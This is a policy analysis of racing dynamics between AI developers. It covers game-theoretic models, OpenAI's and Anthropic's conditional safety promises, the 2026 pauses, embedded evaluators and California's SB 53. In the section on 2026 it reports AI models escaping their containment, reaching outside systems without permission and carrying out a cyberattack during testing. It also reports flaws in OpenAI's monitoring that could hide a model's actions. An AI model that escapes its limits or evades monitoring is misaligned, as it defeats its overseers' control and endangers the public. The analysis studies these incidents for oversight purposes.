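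A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But with n equal teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at

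s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its safety alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues worked out similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
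|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

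Knowledge of capabilities usually increases the danger too, although at low enmity and low μ teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by e. If it were any higher, the team in second place would gain by cutting safety to overtake the leader. This gives some support to Anthropic's promise to delay only while it leads, but a small lead may allow little safety. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

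In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, one team wins, and there is one possible disaster. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching the equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to one another, but they don't model those steps. Teams in the model also can't make promises or punish rivals. A simpler kind of game shows more clearly what a conditional promise would change.

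### A dilemma or a problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cutting safety no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither cut it. In the invented example below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cautious | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, each player prefers to be cautious as long as the other is. A company might have these preferences if the extra sales from cutting safety mattered less to it than the added risk of an accident.

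| Assurance game | B cautious | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A lax | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing, which it frames as a prisoner's dilemma. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which matters because the usual reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma treats the other player's choice as fixed.

The heads of two leading developers have described something closer to an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts their exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they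 are only weak evidence of what either would do.

The two economists explored when firms face each kind of problem in a second paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

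- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing isn't.

One of their examples uses an effective hazard of 0.9, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. On their measure of discounted profit, two level firms would earn 0.40 each by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. A firm with a small lead earns 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races from the start. The firms are therefore in an assurance game, and even this small loss from slowing down alone is enough to keep a firm racing against a rival that always races.

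Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma and no promise to respond in kind would restrain them. The public bears the harm, which the model leaves out of the firms' calculations. The model also gives both firms the same estimate of the danger, but developers may disagree about it. A company that thinks racing is safe will race even if its more worried competitor offers to slow down.

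### Adding a conditional clause

Now suppose that B adopts a relaxation clause. It starts cautious, and relaxes once it has confirmed that A is lax. If the payoffs in the two tables are points per month, A's total over ten months is:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A stays cautious | 30 | 40 |
| A cuts safety and B never responds | 40 | 30 |
| A cuts safety and B relaxes after two months | 24 | 22 |
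| A cuts safety and B relaxes after seven months | 34 | 27 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the clause deters A if B responds in less than five months. In the assurance game, A has no reason to cut safety if B is cautious, so the clause has nothing to deter.

In the assurance game, the clause insures B against misjudging A. If A is lax from the start, B gets 10 points by staying cautious throughout but 18 by relaxing after two months. Without the clause, B should start cautious only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be careful. With the clause, a one-in-six chance is enough, because B has much less to lose by trying. So a company that would never promise unconditional caution might be willing to make a conditional promise.

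Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make such cooperation likelier. They wrote the paper while working at OpenAI. Their factors correspond closely to features of the two games:

- **High trust:** each developer expects the other to be cautious.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are cautious.
- **Low exposure:** a cautious developer loses little if its rival is lax.
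- **Low advantage:** a lax developer gains little from its rival's caution.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if both are lax.

A relaxation clause lowers exposure, and it lowers the advantage of being lax if rivals expect a prompt response. But it can damage trust, because each developer knows that the other has reserved the right to relax its safeguards. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if profit were their only motive. They don't believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Writing a framework in the expectation that rivals will be careless could have the same effect.

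They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better. If that were true of AI, developers would gain less by cutting safety than they expect, and would have less need for such a clause.

### Would the threat deter a rival?

Economists have made a similar argument about shops that promise to match any competitor's price. The promise can keep prices high, even though it sounds competitive, because a competitor that cuts its price knows the shop will match it and few customers will switch. Steven Salop set out this reasoning in 1986. Applied to AI, it suggests that a rival has little reason to drop its misuse filters if OpenAI would soon drop its own and win back any customers it had lost.

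*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more formal support, showing that two firms can sustain a safe pace if both threaten to race forever after either departs from it. This holds provided each firm gains more from pacing than from racing and the hazard is low enough for the threat to be credible. In the paper's main model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately and without error, so neither ever has to carry out the threat.

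OpenAI's clause is a much weaker threat than either of these. A shop can easily check a rival's price, because it is public and customers who want a match will bring the evidence. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously, which takes time. It says only that it may respond, and it promises to remain more protective than the rival, so the rival would keep some of its advantage. The response would also mostly hurt other people. Matching a price cut helps a shop's customers, whereas weakening safeguards to match a rival may expose the public to more danger. Rivals know that the more a developer cares about safety, the less likely it is to carry out the threat.

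Even a quick response may come too late. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of development teams that race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Some teams always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. In the paper's main examples, unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains.

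In a short race for a huge prize, adding the copying teams changes nothing. A copying team is careful in the first round, which puts it behind an unsafe rival, and copying that rival's speed afterwards doesn't close the gap. If s now stands for the unsafe teams' speed, all teams would be better off safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe teams take over even though all teams would be better off safe. As the number of teams in each race rises above two, this range grows until safety doesn't reliably spread at any level of risk.

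In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, the threat of imitation does some good. Copying teams confine unsafe behaviour to lower-risk situations. They do better than always-safe teams if outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, but worse if detection is likely. However, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which uses the same race model, reports that adding a copying strategy does not make outcomes safer.

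These results suggest that a relaxation clause is more likely to deter a rival in the ordinary market for chatbots and coding tools, where companies compete for customers every month. It would be much less useful in a race to automate AI research, if the first company to succeed could pull away from the rest. The models are too simple to show which kind of competition AI developers face. Han and colleagues assume that a team sees its rival's last move correctly. They also judge outcomes by the teams' average benefits, so they sometimes recommend encouraging risk-taking when the danger is low.

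### How a misjudgement can start a descent

Real developers can't see their rivals' last moves accurately, and they are likely to underestimate their rivals' safeguards. A company knows all its own safeguards but only some of its rival's, and it may count the ones it can't see as missing.

Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that would score 90 out of 100 on a perfect measure. Each has a clause like OpenAI's, underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points, and keeps its own 1 point above that estimate. A sees B at 80 and relaxes to 81. B then sees A at 71 and relaxes to 72. A then drops to 63, and B to 54. Neither company wanted a race, and each believes it has stayed more protective than the other.

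Each step lowers protection by the error minus the margin, which here is 9 points. A required margin of more than 10 points would have prevented even the first step. OpenAI's clause sets no margin, so the main check on such a descent is its requirement to confirm rigorously, which can correct only errors that OpenAI can detect from outside.

An error does the most harm in the assurance game, where deterrence is least needed. Suppose that at the start of the ten-month example, B wrongly decides that A is lax and relaxes its own safeguards. A has the same clause and relaxes two months later, and neither company restores its safeguards. Together they get 42 points instead of 60 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 40 instead of 80 in the assurance game. The size of the loss depends on the invented payoffs, but in an assurance game the companies always lose an outcome that both preferred and that neither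 had reason to abandon.

Doubt can have the same effect even if nobody acts on a mistaken observation. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and learns only after a delay if the other has stopped. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow a rival into unsafe behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play technology companies racing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who got furthest won a bonus, but players who won or tied could lose everything they had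 earned. The probability of that loss rose with their share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest statistical models, if a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

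The findings about opponents and race position come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and they don't establish cause and effect. The players were not executives with lawyers and safety teams, their risks affected only themselves, and they saw their opponent's moves accurately. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that one developer's cuts would lead to another's, but it can't show how often a developer would respond to cuts that never happened.

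### What one very lax rival can do

If developers could measure safeguards accurately, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. A company whose safeguards scored 90 could cite a rival's score of 70 and drop to 71. The rival would then have no laxer company to cite, so it would have to stay at 70. No company could use the clause to fall below the level of the laxest developer.

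But that level may be very low. Suppose three developers score 90, 85 and 80, and a fourth scores 10. If the first three all have a clause like OpenAI's, each can cite the fourth and drop to 11. All three would still be keeping their promise to stay above the rival they cite, but the average across the four companies would fall from 66 to 11. The floor does almost nothing in this case, so the only real restraint is OpenAI's limit on overall risk, which is weakest for misuse filters.

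If each company had to stay above the median of its competitors, a single outlier could no longer set the standard for the rest. The company at 90, with rivals at 85, 80 and 10, could fall only to 81. The company at 85 could also fall to 81, and the company at 80 could not relax at all. This rule would still depend on accurate measurement, and it would fail if most developers became careless.

### Would it help if developers knew more about each other?

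Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that openness helps firms hold back. The results differ mostly because the teams can do different things with the information. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives it a reason to cut safety. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

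Firms are less discouraged from racing when they can do it secretly. Suppose that a firm can hide its progress for six months before releasing a model, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of progress at top speed before its rival finds out, and keep it even if the rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is moderate, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. They suggest that placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies could shorten the delay.

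Detecting a rival's restraint faster does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop second. A firm that will quickly learn its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, and the rival may be waiting for the same reason. When trust is moderate, more transparency can first destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough. Anthropic's promise to delay when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful could cause a similar problem, because two companies with that promise might each wait for the other to demonstrate its safety first.

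A mutual agreement could remove the need to wait. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds an option to the race model in which two teams commit to each other to act safely and a team that breaks the commitment is punished. OpenAI and Anthropic each made their promises alone, so a careless rival has broken no agreement with either of them. If OpenAI responds to that rival by relaxing its own safeguards, much of the harm may fall on the public instead of on the rival.

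## What have developers done under competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly cited a rival's conduct as its reason for relaxing a safeguard. This is based on company posts and press coverage, which fall well short of a systematic audit. The lack of such a statement is better evidence about OpenAI, which would have to acknowledge an adjustment under section 4.3, than about Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could let a rival's model influence a decision without telling anyone.

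Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in anticipation of careless rivals, and in July it still said that this situation had not arisen.

OpenAI may also lack the information needed to meet its clause's conditions, which may be part of why the clause has gone unused. On November 30, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company in that position could hardly "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own.

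### Signs of haste

The best-known lapse of 2025 was OpenAI's launch of GPT-4.1 without a safety report. In announcing its new framework that April, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so it could omit the report without breaking the promise.

A competitor later supplied some of the missing information. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, but judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards for the tests, so the results don't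 show how the models behave with all their protections in place. Even so, the exercise gave each company better evidence about its rival's models than a system card would.

Press reports in 2025 also claimed that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quoted Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at OpenAI, as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated testing can be faster without being worse, because software can repeat in hours what would take people weeks. But a shorter review may leave less time to investigate unexpected results.

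In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside organisations had tested early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. It named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI had therefore not given up outside testing, although the list does not show that each tester had enough time.

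The clearest evidence of competitive pressure dates from December 2025, when Google was catching up with ChatGPT. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, summarised Wall Street Journal reports that Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to put ChatGPT's quality ahead of other projects. He postponed commercial projects such as advertising and a personal assistant, so this does not show that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard. Altman also wanted to make better use of user feedback, which Tangermann warned could make the models more sycophantic. Competition could cause this kind of harm without affecting any safeguard in OpenAI's framework, which deals with much larger dangers.

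A more serious accusation followed in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models had carried out during testing in July. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet tested that claim. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given a different explanation in August, saying that the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Both accounts could be true, since a company in a hurry is more likely to make that kind of mistake.

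An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI was objecting to taking the blame alone and did not use the comparison with its rivals to argue for weaker safeguards.

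### Pauses and delays in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their models had got past the limits meant to contain them and reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI's pauses followed these incidents.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research work in which models could run code or reach the internet | Until each type of work passed a review | The July incident |
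| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To gather more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A gap in its network controls |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | More time to meet its safety standards |
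| Anthropic, reported by December 1 | Initial training of new advanced models | Six weeks | Not a response to safety incidents |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August pause and moved safety research to the newly secured systems first. OpenAI said the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

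OpenAI tied some of these pauses to its safeguards instead of a date. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements. Infosecurity Magazine, covering the same announcement, reported that work on Astra remained paused until the company finished upgrading the systems it ran on. In effect, this was the plain if-then commitment described earlier, with no exception for competitors.

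The September pause was shorter but covered more of OpenAI's work. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report summarising a post that OpenAI published in November. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quoted OpenAI's two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own system to find weaknesses. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not estimate it.

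Astra's rating as a Critical cyber risk did not delay its release for long. OpenAI first warned on August 7 that the model might reach that level, and began releasing it on September 3, less than four weeks later. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This let OpenAI withhold the model's most dangerous abilities from most customers and lose much less revenue than if it had not sold the model at all.

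OpenAI gave up more when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had shelved a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a delay left it without a competitive product.

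Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest of those in the table whose length is known. It was reported in a Greek news article, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch and does not date the decision. Anthropic can pause without invoking Appendix A, so the delay does not show that it believed it had a clear lead. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had separately paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

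### Why did they hold back?

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. The September pause came within days of the incident that prompted it, and OpenAI's conditions for resuming mostly required it to fix what had gone wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay does not fit this pattern if its own account is right.

Fear of regulation probably contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reported that the US president had floated further controls on AI development, and this was before OpenAI announced the pause. A company that pauses voluntarily can hope to persuade politicians that a mandatory pause is unnecessary.

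California did not sue OpenAI until November 16, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the pauses of August and September. OpenAI could still have expected legal trouble. Several attorneys general were investigating breaches tied to its models, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Another breach would have been much harder to defend in court if the company had carried on as before. The lawsuit seeks an order requiring safe testing, so the law may be a larger reason for any restraint OpenAI shows from now on.

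OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and it publicised its caution. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quoted OpenAI's statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The publicity gave OpenAI something in return for the pause, though the pause may still have been sincere.

A shortage of computing power may have made slowing down cheaper. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI could use idle training computers to serve customers, a pause would have cost it less than it seemed to. The shortage might have made OpenAI more willing to pause, but it doesn't explain the timing.

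These explanations overlap, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year. Siddiqui also reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, which suggests he thought OpenAI should not attempt a broader slowdown alone.

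The pauses also do not test the main argument for clauses that depend on competitors. OpenAI stopped because its own models had misbehaved, and even a company that cared only about marginal risk would have had good reason to stop. A harder test would come if a rival released an equally capable open-weight model and OpenAI had to decide whether to keep an expensive filter against biological misuse.

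### OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's framework does not require it to match a safer rival, so this promise was voluntary.

Competition was not the only reason for OpenAI's assessments. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had each already placed a researcher at OpenAI for a trial from July 21 to August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. When OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, it said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord, ITPro reported.

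In the July trial, the two researchers used this access to find several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of a model's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

The November agreements are longer and more varied. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article, sets out their terms:

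| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on internal-only models |
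| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The article welcomes the agreements but concludes they do not meet Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports similar criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". Korbak may have a grievance, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

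The terms for publishing results have improved since the trial. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo still needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it can publish anything it learns from talking to employees, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

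Competition encouraged this openness but also limits it. Anthropic's pledge put pressure on OpenAI to make one too, but AI companies worry that evaluators might take their secrets to rivals, as CNA reported. An evaluator that works for several developers could compare their safeguards better than anyone else, which gives each developer a reason to restrict what it sees.

### Do independent scores show who keeps their promises?

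The available scores mostly measure what developers disclose. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 assessment by the Stanford University research centre CRFM, grades the company on separate questions about its models. OpenAI scored 0 for explaining how it acquires training data, although it had named public information, partners, users and researchers as its broad sources. Scores on such questions don't show whether a developer has kept its safety promises, because they depend on how much it publishes.

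An assessor scoring compliance would need to compare each promise with what the company did, including decisions it never announced. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments in the November agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

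## What do California's SB 53 and similar state laws require of a developer that relaxes safeguards?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, allows a developer to relax its safeguards for any reason, including a rival's carelessness. The developer must follow its own published framework, publish any material change to it with a justification, and not mislead anyone about the danger. The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and no official has to approve a release.

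The legislature declared that it intended SB 53 "to create more transparency", a modest aim that the bill's history helps explain. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 only after lawmakers had softened it to overcome industry resistance. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the late changes included requiring a framework only from large developers and narrowing some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

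### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, has used more than 10^26 computing operations. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would be a frontier model.

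Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer under the act. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, whether or not the revenue came from AI.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts, plus summaries of its risk assessments |
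| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no such statement about its compliance with its framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers.

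A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, but it must comply with the framework once it has published it. Breaking a promise that was voluntary in 2025 can therefore now lead to a fine.

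### Does a rival's model count as public information?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

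The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if anyone can already find it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion covers a laboratory protocol printed in a textbook, but not one that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot or open-weight model, even a small open-weight model trained with far less than 10^26 operations.

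A developer therefore cannot use the exception to argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk because a competitor's model gives the same answers. It might instead argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attackers would otherwise have used the competitor's model. That argument is weak because two models can both contribute materially to the same harm, and the words "other than a foundation model" would have little purpose if a developer could rely on competitors' models under another part of the definition.

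The exception could still widen because of rivals. If users copied a rival model's answers onto an ordinary website, the website would arguably count as a source other than a foundation model. But the exception covers only information substantially similar to what such a source provides, so it would not obviously cover a model's answers to an amateur's questions about why a particular experiment keeps failing.

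SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The framework's limit on overall risk, in section 4.3, covers only disasters that cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Weaker safeguards that made an attack killing 200 people more likely might stay within that limit and still increase catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

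These requirements determine what a developer's framework must address, but they don't limit how much risk the developer may accept. SB 53 does not prohibit a framework that lets a company acknowledge that its model poses a catastrophic risk, explain that a rival's unprotected model makes its own contribution to that risk small, and go ahead.

### A filter removed from one access tier

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. It stops filtering requests for this help on one tier, which is open to any business with a paid account, but keeps the filters on its other products. It says it did this because a rival has released an equally capable model without protection. Under SB 53, the developer would have to take the following steps.

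1. **Check the framework.** If the developer has promised these filters on every product that uses a model with this ability, it breaks the law by removing them before it changes the promise. If it has promised only to reduce risk to an acceptable level, it can decide that it still complies.

2. **Publish any change to the framework.** After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It does not have to wait before acting on the change, so customers could use the unfiltered tier for four weeks before the public learns of it. The justification does not have to name the rival or include evidence about the rival's safeguards.

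3. **Decide whether a new model report is due.** The developer must publish one when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A filter that screens questions and answers is usually separate from the model, so the developer could say that the model has not changed. That would be harder to argue if it had retrained the model to refuse less often. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial.

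4. **Keep its public statements accurate.** The developer could not go on telling customers that biological filters protect all its products. Nor could it claim that removing them added no risk if its own tests showed otherwise. A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

5. **Report to the state where required.** The summaries that a large developer normally sends to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months cover risks from its internal use of models, so they need not mention a change for customers. If an attacker used the tier to kill more than 50 people, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. It would not have to report an attempt that the police stopped.

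The largest gap is in the second step, because the 30-day notice applies to changes in the framework and not to changes in the safeguards. A developer that removes a filter must amend its framework and explain why if the framework specifies that filter, but may not have to give notice if the framework promises only "appropriate" protection. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

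The developer also makes every judgement on which the marginal-risk argument depends. It judges whether the rival's model is as capable, how many attackers would switch to it, and whether to restore the filters if the rival withdraws that model. SB 53 does not require outside confirmation of any of these judgements.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the change. Customers on the unfiltered tier could discover the missing filters by asking a few questions, but they couldn't see weaker monitoring or security for the model's weights. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

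The act's whistleblower protections are among its stronger parts. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and normally share their reports with its directors every quarter. An engineer in such a role who was told to switch off a filter in breach of the framework could therefore report it. If the framework allowed the change, there would be no violation to report, but the engineer could still warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public.

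### The legal framework and the voluntary one

OpenAI and Anthropic have each split their safety promises between a document written to satisfy the law and another that they describe as their own policy. The clauses that depend on competitors are in those policies, not in the documents written for the law.

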